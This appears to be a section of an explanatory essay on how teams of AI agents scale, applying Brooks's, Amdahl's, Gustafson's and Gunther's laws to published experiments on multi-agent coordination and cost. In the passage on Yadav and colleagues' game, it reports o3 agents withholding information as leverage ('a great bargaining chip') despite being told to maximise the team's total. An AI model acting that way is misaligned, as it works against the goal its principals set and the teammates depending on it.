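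Good documentation did not save the projects that Brooks saw move to new teams, but agents also leave a transcript of everything they read and did. A new agent cannot load hundreds of transcripts, but it can search them. The search may recover some of the reasons that nobody thought to put in the notes, though not anything the director never typed.

### Adding agents to a late project

Brooks's narrow law mostly fails for agents when it comes to training, because no worker has to stop to teach a new agent and the agent's reading takes minutes. The tokens still cost money, but usually little compared with the work itself. The demand on the director's time is more serious, because one person has to write the briefing and check the results.

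None of the experiments above added agents to a project that was already late, but the running example allows a rough estimate. Suppose five agents are running the 40 variations, and 30 remain at the deadline. The five agents need another six hours. The researcher checks each batch of five as it arrives, taking ten minutes per result, and finishes 6 hours and 50 minutes after the deadline.

Suppose the researcher first spends an hour updating the briefing and then starts 20 more agents. The original five finish five variations during that hour, and all 25 agents complete the other 25 in the next hour. The variations are separate jobs, so nobody has to divide the work again. The runs end after little more than two hours instead of six. But the researcher still has 30 results to check and finishes after about 6 hours and 15 minutes, 35 minutes sooner than without the new agents. If updating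 the briefing takes two hours, the researcher finishes after seven hours, which is ten minutes later than without them.

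## Dividing one task among many agents

The 20 extra agents in that example saved the researcher 35 minutes at best, because they did not speed up the checking. Most jobs contain some work that extra workers cannot shorten. This work limits how fast a team can finish, even if newcomers learn instantly and communication takes no time.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Gene Amdahl, an architect of the IBM computers for which Brooks's team wrote the operating system, made this point about processors in 1967. Suppose one worker needs an hour for a job. Any number of workers can share a fraction p of it, but the remaining 1 − p, the serial fraction, has to happen in order. With s workers, the shared part takes p/s hours and the serial part takes as long as before. The speed-up is therefore

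S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If p, the share of the work that can be divided, is 0.9, eight agents finish 4.7 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents finish 9.9 times as fast. No number of agents can reach 10, because the serial tenth of a one-hour job still takes six minutes. If the director pauses idle agents, they stop using tokens, and most of the waste comes from briefing them. Having 1,000 agents read 100,000 tokens each would cost $800 at full price.

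The running example has 60 hours of work, of which 8 are serial (the specification, the matching of the main result and the write-up). That makes p about 0.87 and the maximum speed-up 7.5. The real schedule does worse than the formula:

| Agents | Speed-up by Amdahl's law | Hours in the running example | Actual speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 21 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 16 | 3.8 |
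| 40 | 6.5 | 12 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 12 | 5 |

The law assumes that workers can divide the shared part as finely as they like. Here the code divides into only four parts of three hours each, and a variation takes an hour however many agents are free. The table also leaves out the time the researcher spends checking the variations. With one agent, the researcher can check each variation while the next one runs, but with forty, all the results arrive together and the write-up has to wait 6 hours and 40 minutes for the checks. With that wait included, forty agents are only about 3.2 times as fast as one.

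John Gustafson, a computer scientist, replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same problem sooner. Eight hundred agents could run 800 variations in the same 12 hours, if the write-up took no longer. One agent would need 820 hours, so the speed-up is 68, compared with Amdahl's limit of 7.5. Both calculations are correct, but Gustafson's applies when the work grows with the number of agents, and Amdahl's applies when the researcher wants a fixed result by Friday.

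Gustafson's reply helps only if the extra work is worth doing. The bill for the variations would rise from about $340 to $6,700, and the researcher would spend weeks checking results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* restates the reply for agents as getting through more routine problems in the same time, and contrasts this with exploring new ground.

### Tests on teams of up to five

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (March 2026), Elizabeth Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether Amdahl's law holds for teams of agents. Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The teams did three coding jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing images. Each job had 20 subtasks, each of which was a single function with an exact specification and tests that the researchers had already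 written.

The researchers wrote three versions of each job. In the highly parallel version, 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten subtasks formed a chain in which each function relied on the one before, and in the highly serial version 16 did. By Amdahl's law, five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one on the highly parallel version, 1.7 times as fast on the mixed version and 1.2 times as fast on the highly serial version.

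In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks before the agents started and gave each chain of subtasks to a single agent. The speed-ups followed the predicted order, from the largest on highly parallel jobs to almost none on highly serial ones. Even on highly parallel jobs, the speed-up was typically about 2.2, significantly below Amdahl's limit. This shortfall came mainly from the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash teams, while the Claude teams did not fall significantly short.

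On the highly serial jobs, teams used, on average, 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. Agents with nothing to do used some of those tokens on chatter. In one Gemini run on a mixed job, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. An idle agent kept offering to help, said it would stand by and cheer, and congratulated its teammate on each finished subtask.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks. The median speed-up across all runs was 0.88, compared with 1.36 when the program had assigned the work, so the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that teammates had finished, and tried to write functions that relied on others not yet written. In one run, all three agents claimed the first subtask, which was to format a number, and one rounded to three decimal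 places while another rounded to two. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

Self-organised teams also had more idle rounds, in which agents sent messages but completed nothing. One Claude agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens but were no faster.

One advantage of letting agents choose their own work was less waiting for slow teammates, because a fast agent could pick up whatever was left. The slowest agent in a round typically took 1.42 seconds longer than the average, against 2.64 seconds when the program assigned the work. Saving about a second per round did not make up for the conflicts, but the advantage could matter more on jobs where one agent gets stuck for hours.

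The gap between the two arrangements may be larger than the difference in medians. The researchers repeated runs that had not finished after 80 rounds and left out those that kept failing. All 91 repeats were of self-organised teams, so the published speed-ups are based on the better runs. The system also accepted agents' own reports that a subtask was done without checking them.

However, the assigning program knew every dependency in advance, which no manager of a real project does. A researcher usually discovers dependencies during the work. In the running example, the best learning rate may turn out to depend on the data set, so two variations that looked independent have to run one after the other. The experiment is good evidence that somebody should divide the work before agents start, but much weaker evidence that a lead agent could divide it well. We can also infer little about teams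 of a thousand from teams of five.

Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* found the same broad pattern on other jobs, with large gains from teams on parallel tasks and sometimes losses on sequential ones. Even with newer models, teams are not clearly worth the extra money. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant. A director could instead spend the extra money on having a single agent think for longer.

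### When the serial part is a person

The researcher's checks were part of the serial work in the running example, and better agents would not necessarily remove them. Jacky Liang built a model of this problem in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. It treats a task as a series of E decisions. An agent can guess what the human wants for most of them, but a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, which means that the agent cannot reliably predict the human's intent and the human has to spell it out. The human also has to verify the output, correct errors and divide up the task. If each of these has a fixed average cost per decision, written c with a subscript, total human effort is

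H = (ν + c_verify + c_correct + c_divide) × E.

The novel fraction has the same role as the serial fraction in Amdahl's law. Better agents make the sum in brackets smaller, so each task takes less human effort, but that effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task unless all four terms are zero. In that case, the human has nothing more to do after giving the goal.

Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. With 30% of decisions novel, an ordinary agent needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision on the longest tasks, and a more capable agent that caught most of its own mistakes needed 0.36. In both cases, total effort grew in proportion to the number of decisions. This was almost inevitable, because the code assigns a fixed average amount of human effort to every decision. Liang calls the result essentially bookkeeping and offers the simulations as a check on the algebra,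 not as proof, so whether the model is right still depends on its assumptions.

Some of the model's assumptions look too strong for many agents doing similar jobs. The model assumes that a human must inspect at least a fixed share of the output. But a director who wants to know how often agents get a variation wrong can check a random sample of 50, and the estimate is about as good for 8,000 variations as for 800. Sampling won't find every bad result, so it doesn't help when each one matters. One instruction can also settle many decisions, such as "use the same data set throughout." Liang accepts this but expects it to reduce human effort by a constant factor, without much changing how that effort grows.

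Liang thinks that if the model fails, the most likely reason is that agents learn. An agent that learned the human's preferences during a task would ask less and less often, so the effort of specifying would grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. The memory experiments in the previous section showed that agents do not yet learn this well on the job.

The more contentious assumption is that agents cannot supply the novelty themselves. The model uses "novel" in two senses. In the formula, a decision is novel if the agent cannot guess what the human wants. In the discussion of research, a problem is novel if nobody knows the answer, and Liang concludes that agents will be very good at exploiting existing knowledge but mediocre at extending it. A problem can be novel in the second sense but not the first. A mathematician who asks for a proof or disproof of a conjecture has stated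 the whole intent in one sentence, even if settling the conjecture takes ideas nobody has had.

The second claim, which predicts mediocrity at the frontier, does not hold in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents ten results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In May the company had published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Liang did allow that agents might explore without human help in fields where a machine can verify the results, and named mathematics as one. The formula is consistent with these results, because the humans' intent was easy to state and a proof is relatively easy to check.

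The evidence for a limit is better when agents get no outside feedback. Evans (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, found that language models left to interact with one another for 200 to 1,000 rounds converged on similar content, even though the wording kept changing. This happened across model families, and none of the 13 remedies tried, including different prompts and different mixes of agents, reliably restored the variety. A team that runs code or submits proofs to a checker can learn from the results that an idea has failed. A team brainstorming research directions may have no such check, and the director might then have to supply the new ideas.

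### Naam's case against swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that it is mostly a mistake to hope that a million agents will find a great many new ideas because one agent can sometimes find one. He distinguishes speed from intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. Extra agents add speed because they can work on many problems at once. On harder problems, he argues, the gains from extra agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

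Naam criticizes forecasts in which AI systems improve their own successors and huge numbers of copies make this process explosive. He compares the gains measured in experiments with the gains these forecasts assume, for up to 100 agents and then, by extrapolation, for up to a billion. The measured gains are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* identifies a similar problem in economic models of growth, which allow for diminishing returns to research but assume that society can use any amount of research effort at once. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research would probably produce an explosion, but that it could come later.

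Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 60%. This is suggestive at most, because researchers use tokens for many things besides experiments, and the experiments may have become more ambitious.

A small calculation shows why the returns could shrink so fast. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents succeeds is 63%, and 10,000 agents are almost certain to succeed. But if the chance is one in a million, 10,000 agents have only a 1% chance between them. Using ten times as many agents therefore makes it possible to solve problems that are about ten times less likely to be solved in a single attempt, and each further step of that size requires another tenfold increase in agents and cost. Copies of one model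 also tend to fail in the same way, so the step is probably smaller in practice.

Agents that share what they find can do better than this. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents a common directory and no fixed roles, and compared them with agents working independently. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well as 4k independent ones, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. This growth challenges Naam's argument because it means that returns diminish more slowly when agents communicate, whereas a constant fourfold advantage would have left Naam's diminishing returns in place. The gains were small in absolute terms, since even the largest team, with 33 agents, solved only about 8% of the tasks.

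Other tests by Park and colleagues were closer to research. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked together to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Their program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. In these experiments, agents could see how well an idea had worked, and one agent's breakthrough gave the others a better starting point. Without a clear measure of progress, or with little computing power, independent agents sometimes did better.

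*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) similarly reports that, across eight benchmarks, teams gained most where they could recognise correct reasoning once it appeared. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, teams that had learned how to organise themselves answered 66.7% of questions correctly. Counting a question as correct whenever any member answered it correctly alone would give a score of 59.0%, so the teams must have solved some problems that none of their members could solve alone.

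Other results support Naam. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent, using the same tools and scoring for all of them. At most one of the six did better than the single agent on average, and the other five scored between 2.6 and 11.3 points lower and cost more. The comparison used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so it is better evidence about the design of those systems than about what current agents can do together. Naam's claim seems to hold for problems where agents cannot tell a good idea from a bad one, but it seems too pessimistic for problems where they can.

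### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

The strongest evidence against Naam's argument came from mathematics, a month before he published. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. The question was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen. A group of agents found the proof, with about 10,000 running at once.

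They were part of a larger effort that began on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI started agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. It used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could communicate only within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, staff told some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. At least some of the groups were therefore trying to prove a false statement. Dividing the work this way would be odd in a human department, but it is a sensible use of tokens when nobody knows the answer.

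Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and gave these to the groups as new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

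The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion written tokens. Simon Willison, a software developer, calculated that the 300 billion tokens for the whole effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million.

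This was a single, very hard problem, so the result is evidence against the view that swarms are good only for many easier ones. It also shows a way around Amdahl's law. Much of the work was a search in which groups could follow different approaches and most could fail, so nobody had to divide the proof into 10,000 parts that would fit together. The serial part was the sequence of discoveries, in which the Navier–Stokes groups built on the earlier Euler solution. Ten times as many agents would not necessarily have shortened that sequence.

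OpenAI's account describes only a few decisions made by people. They chose the problems and the versions, moved agents to the most promising problem and arranged for the groups to share what they had learned. These decisions mattered, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. But the number of decisions did not grow with the number of agents, and Lean checked the work. In the running example, by contrast, the researcher has no program that can check whether an agent misread the paper.

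It is less clear whether the agents supplied all the new ideas. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, the latter of Anthropic, had been working on the same problems. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The Euler result, which took about 100 agents rather than 10,000, is therefore the clearer evidence that agents can find new ideas.

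That also leaves Naam's argument partly defensible. The model was new and still in training, and OpenAI moved the agents to an improved version during the run. Some of the progress that seems to come from using many agents may have come from the better model. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give a hundred agents the same model and the same Euler solution, and see how far they got with Navier–Stokes.

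## Messages between agents as the team grows

The roughly 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes formed about 50 million pairs but sent only 2.7 million messages. If each message went to one other agent, at least 94% of the pairs exchanged no messages, partly because agents could write only to their own group. On average, the agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent.

Brooks's formula counts channels, the pairs of workers who may need to exchange information. A channel adds no load until someone uses it, so the formula gives an upper limit. The actual load depends on how the director organises the team.

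### Three patterns of contact

Suppose a team works in rounds, and each worker ends every round with a 500-token report. If the workers have no contact, nobody reads the reports until someone combines them at the end. If all the workers are in contact with each other, each one reads all the other reports after every round. The third option is to send every report to a lead agent, which replies to each worker with a 500-token message.

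| Workers | Pairs | Full contact: tokens each worker reads per round | Full contact: tokens the team reads | Through a lead: tokens the lead reads | Through a lead: tokens the team reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 40 | 780 | 19,500 | 780,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 499,500 | 499.5 million | 500,000 | 1 million |

Each worker writes one report per round regardless of team size, but every other worker has to read it, so full contact gets expensive as the team grows. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for reading, a round of full contact costs about $6 with 40 workers and $4,000 with 1,000. If the reports go through a lead instead, the same rounds cost 32 cents and $8.

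But the lead reads as much as any worker in the full-contact team. Anyone who wants to follow the whole team's work still has to read everything, and having a lead only saves the others from doing so too. With 40 workers, the lead reads 100,000 tokens in five rounds, which is about the amount that made Claude Opus 4.5 unreliable in LOCA-bench.

The 40 variations in the running example can run without contact between the workers, but all the checking then comes at once, at the end. The workers also can't warn one another, so if one finds that the data set is full of duplicates, the other 39 carry on using it.

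### From 10 agents to 20

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents help one another when sending information carries no penalty. In its game, 10 agents share 100 pieces of information for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what, and every agent is told to maximise the team's total. The best strategy is to ask for whatever is missing, answer every request and submit finished tasks immediately. A script that did this completed 204 tasks.

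Any agent may message any other, so doubling the team from 10 to 20 agents multiplies the number of channels by 4.2, from 45 to 190. The number of messages grew more slowly. With 20 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 293 tasks, up from 161, and sent 4.3 messages per task, up from 3.1, so it sent about 2.5 times as many messages in total. For seven of the eight models, the total grew by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which completed no more tasks with 20 agents than with 10, though its runs varied so much that this could be chance.

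Some of the growth in messages comes from the design of the game. With 100 pieces divided among 20 agents, each agent starts with fewer pieces and has to ask for more. The script's messages per task also rose, from 7.7 to 11.5. Output per agent fell for six of the eight models, by 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The worst failures arose when agents had to answer each other's requests, and had little to do with the number of channels. Ten agents running OpenAI's o3 completed only 34 tasks, with 29 messages per task. When software answered every request on the agents' behalf, they reached 95% of the script's total. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer, they reached 15%. Yadav and colleagues found talk of withholding or leverage in 39% of o3's written thoughts, including a reference to a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip."

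Brooks's formula doesn't account for agents that don't answer messages. Short instructions can help with this problem. Adding the best strategy to the instructions, in three short steps, raised o3's output by 83% and GPT-5-mini's by 99%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less prompting. But even two agents, with only one channel between them, can have trouble. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

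### Gunther's Universal Scalability Law

Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, worked on the same problem in large computer systems. In 1993, according to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), he drew attention to the possibility that coordinating extra units costs more than the work they do. His Universal Scalability Law gives the capacity of N workers as a multiple of one worker's:

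X(N) = N/(1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1)).

The numerator is what N workers would achieve if they never got in one another's way. The coefficient a represents queuing for a shared resource. Agents queue when they share a single test machine, or when only one at a time can merge its code into the main version. The coefficient b represents the work of keeping pairs consistent. When one of the four agents writing code in the running example changes the data format, the other three have to find out and adjust.

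*Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) classifies computing jobs by these two kinds of overhead. Parallel text search has neither, tasks that need locks have the first, and machines whose copies of the same data drift apart have the second.

If b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with a as the serial fraction. The table uses a = 0.05 and b = 0.002, which are illustrative values, not measurements of agents.

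| Agents | Capacity with b = 0.002 | Capacity with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 22 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| 40 | 6.6 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 19.6 |

With b = 0, capacity keeps rising towards a limit of 1/a, which is 20. With b = 0.002, it peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b), or about 22 agents, which together do 7.4 times the work of one. Ten agents reach 83% of that peak, and a thousand would do less work than one.

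Who communicates with whom affects both coefficients. If workers don't communicate, b is zero, at least until someone combines their results. A lead agent also removes most of b, but it raises a because every worker waits for the same agent. As the team grows, output should therefore level off under a lead, but peak and then decline if every agent communicates with every other.

Gunther based the law on performance measurements from many machines, according to the blog Wide Awake Developers (2018). Agents are messier than processors, because two agents may have different ideas about a design and not notice. In *How to Quantify Scalability*, his overview of the law, Gunther quotes Sam Karlin's remark that models exist to "sharpen the questions" and not to fit the data. That seems the right way to use the law here. A director whose team has slowed down can ask whether the agents are contradicting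 one another or waiting, since a second test machine helps only if they are waiting.

### Five structures compared

The Google Research study of agent teams compared these patterns directly. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The final version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, July 2026), covered 260 combinations across six benchmarks.

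The five structures were a single agent, three agents with no contact, three equal agents that debated for three rounds, a lead with three workers, and a hybrid in which the workers under a lead could also message one another. All had the same prompts and tools and, by design, the same computing budget. The models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate, so −50% means the team succeeded half as often.

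| Benchmark | Single agent's success | No contact | Through a lead | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +57% | +81% | +81% (lead) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% (equals) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% (equals) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34% | +2% | −19% | +2% (no contact) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 52% | −15% | −3% | −2% (hybrid) |
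| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | −70% | −50% | −39% (hybrid) |

Across all tests, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but this average hides important differences between tasks. The finance questions divide naturally because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item in three turns. A team under a lead gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but only the third agent's work was necessary, since looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could see the inventory.

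The structures also differed in how much work they took and how errors spread:

| Structure | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0 | 47% | 1.0 |
| No contact | 11.4 | 58% | 37% | 17.2 |
| Equals | 26.1 | 263% | 48% | 7.8 |
| Lead | 27.7 | 285% | 46% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45% | 5.1 |

Google Research reports that a team with a lead took almost four times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded about as often. The single agent also achieved about three times as much success per token. With success rates so close, the team must have used more tokens, so the matched budgets probably covered only part of the tokens used.

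The error figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of wrong answers. The agents with no contact failed on 63% of tasks and the single agent on 53%, so the team's failure rate was 1.2 times as high, not 17 times. Nobody compared the three agents' outputs before combining them, and even a simple vote might have helped.

A lead did catch some mistakes. Agents working under a lead lost track of established facts in about 8% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. The hybrid had the most coordination failures, at 12%, compared with 2% under a lead and 3% among equals.

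None of this tests Brooks's pair count. Three agents working as equals have three channels between them, and so do a lead and three workers. Multiplying turns by messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for both teams. The paper gives a formula in which the number of turns grows with roughly the 1.7 power of team size, but it is based on teams of one to four agents with different structures, so it doesn't separate the effects of size and structure.

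A smaller test used up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more, while Gemini 2.5 Pro under a lead agent gained little beyond five. These results look like Gunther's curve, but they measure success rather than capacity, and they come from two old models.

### Why a stronger agent gains less from a team

Kim and colleagues found that a single agent's performance was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended not to improve the result. A team can gain only on the tasks that the single agent would fail, but coordination adds overhead to every task. If a single agent solves 35 out of 100 tasks, a team can improve on the other 65, but if it solves 80, only 20 are left. The team can also fail tasks that the single agent would have solved.

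Three newer models fit this account. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The best teams all scored about the same, so the weaker single agents gained most.

The 45% threshold correctly predicted the effect of teams in 15 of the 16 cases (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but each case involved only 20 tasks. Workbench is an exception to the threshold, because teams of equals did slightly better there than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The full statistical model picks the best structure in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but it explains only 37% of the variation in success, down from the 51% that Google Research reported when the study had four benchmarks. Kim and colleagues now call the threshold a practical rule, not a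 universal principle, which seems fair.

The threshold applies to a model on a particular task. A model that no longer needs help with software fixes may still need it with a harder task. In the mathematics test by Lattimer and colleagues, for instance, a team of four solved far more problems than independent agents did.

### The same tokens in one agent

Teams may also do better just because they use more tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and the final answer. The questions required linking several facts, and the agents had no tools.

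With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 42% across four models and two sets of questions, and the teams averaged between 33% and 39%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent barely improved, but three of the five teams nearly caught up with it. The larger budget mostly made up for what the teams had lost by dividing the smaller one.

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's lead with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M a message that an agent writes from C. Then

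I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An agent that sees only the summary therefore cannot beat one that makes perfect use of the original.

Real agents do not use their context perfectly. When the researchers replaced 30% of the context tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than a team working in sequence, but at 70% the team did better. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced the single agent's lead but did not eliminate it.

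The theorem also assumes that the single agent starts with everything in C. Forty agents running 40 variations produce results that no agent had at the start, so their reports add information instead of compressing it. The argument is a good reason not to split a question that one agent can take in whole, but a much weaker reason not to divide a job that involves collecting new evidence. It also doesn't account for the time a team saves by thinking in parallel.

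### Is it still coordination?

The programmer Jason Gorman thinks lines of communication multiply as rapidly among agents as among humans. "Coordinating humans or agents, it's still coordination," he says in a remark quoted in *The Mythical Agent-Month*. He says he would expect a team of 6 to deliver more value than a team of 26, with or without AI.

One can reply, with some justification, that agents' messages take much less time and money than people's, and that a director can impose any structure on a team of agents. An agent reads a 500-token report in seconds for less than half a cent, whereas an hour's meeting between two people takes two hours of work. People talk to whomever they like, whatever the organisation chart shows, but a director can usually keep agents apart by giving them no way to send messages, and can try a different structure without causing resentment.

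Neither point removes the need for the parts to agree. Forbidding the agents in Mieczkowski's experiments to talk would have saved some tokens, but whoever combined their work would still have had to notice that two of them had rounded the same number differently. Gorman is right that dependence between the parts adds work, whoever does it. But the load multiplies as he describes only if everyone has to talk to everyone else. In Yadav and colleagues' game, where any agent could message any other, doubling the team increased the number of messages much less than the number of channels.

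Reducing message overhead also helps less than the size of the reduction suggests. In Gunther's formula, cutting b from 0.002 to 0.00002 raises the best team size from 22 to about 218, but capacity only from 7.4 to 17, because the agents still have to queue. Gorman's own numbers provide a stricter test. With a = 0.05, six agents get more done than 26 only if b is above about 0.006, three times the value in the table. A b that high is plausible for agents that keep rewriting the same files, but very unlikely for agents running separate variations.

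## Shared records in place of messages

Agents that keep rewriting the same files have to keep checking with one another. A director can avoid much of this by giving each agent its own part of the work and having them all read and write a shared record, such as a database, a code repository or a task list. Each agent then communicates through the record instead of with every other agent. A team of 1,000 has 1,000 links to the record instead of 499,500 links between pairs of agents.

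A shared record reduces the number of links, but it reduces reading only if workers look up just what matters for their tasks. If every worker read the whole record, each would read as much as under full contact. Suppose 1,000 workers each write a 500-token report to a database after every round and read the ten reports most relevant to their own work. The team reads 5 million tokens per round, which costs about $40, a hundredth of the price of full contact. Sending the reports through a lead would be cheaper still, but the lead would have to read all of them, while no worker using the database reads more than 5,000 tokens.

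A shared record helps a worker only if the worker knows what to look for and when to look. In the running example, a note that the data set is full of duplicates helps only the agents that read it before starting a variation.

### Information hiding

The Operating System/360 project had a shared record, a workbook of specifications and memos, and Brooks wanted every programmer to see all of it. After about six months it was five feet thick. About 150 pages changed each day, and filing the changes began to take a noticeable part of everyone's working day.

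In the early 1970s, David Parnas, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued nearly the opposite, that programmers work best when they cannot see inside the parts other people write. Each part, or module, should hide a design decision that is likely to change, and other modules should rely only on its interface, a fixed description of what it does. His example was a program that builds an index from lines of text. If programmers divide the program by processing steps, every module depends on how the lines are stored and has to change when the storage method does, but if one module handles storage and hides the method, only that module has to change.

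Parnas proposed that programmers should see only the details of their own part of a system. In 1975 Brooks called dependence on this idea "a recipe for disaster" because it assumed that people would define every interface completely and precisely. He thought that a good information system should expose interface errors. Twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong. But his objection still partly applies to agents, since an agent that sees only its own part may not notice a faulty interface.

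Mathematics written in Lean, a proof-checking language, suits Parnas's method unusually well. A theorem's statement is the interface and its proof is the hidden part, because anyone who uses the theorem needs only the statement. People already collaborate this way. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to "a program manager who sets the architecture of the project" while people around the world fill in the holes.

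### Thirty thousand agents in one repository

Agents that share files can get in one another's way even when statements are good interfaces. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, used 30,000 agents over one week to formalise a 500-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics by rewriting it in Lean. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.5 and worked in a single code repository. "Sketcher" agents translated the definitions and theorems of a chapter and left the proofs blank. "Prover" agents filled in the blanks, and two reviewers checked each contribution, one for the mathematics and the other for code quality.

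An agent that found a problem outside its own task could describe it in a short text file in a shared folder, where another agent would pick it up. This worked even for changes that affected many parts, such as replacing a placeholder definition with the real one and repairing the proofs that relied on it. The team finished all 340 theorems and definitions on its list for about $100,000.

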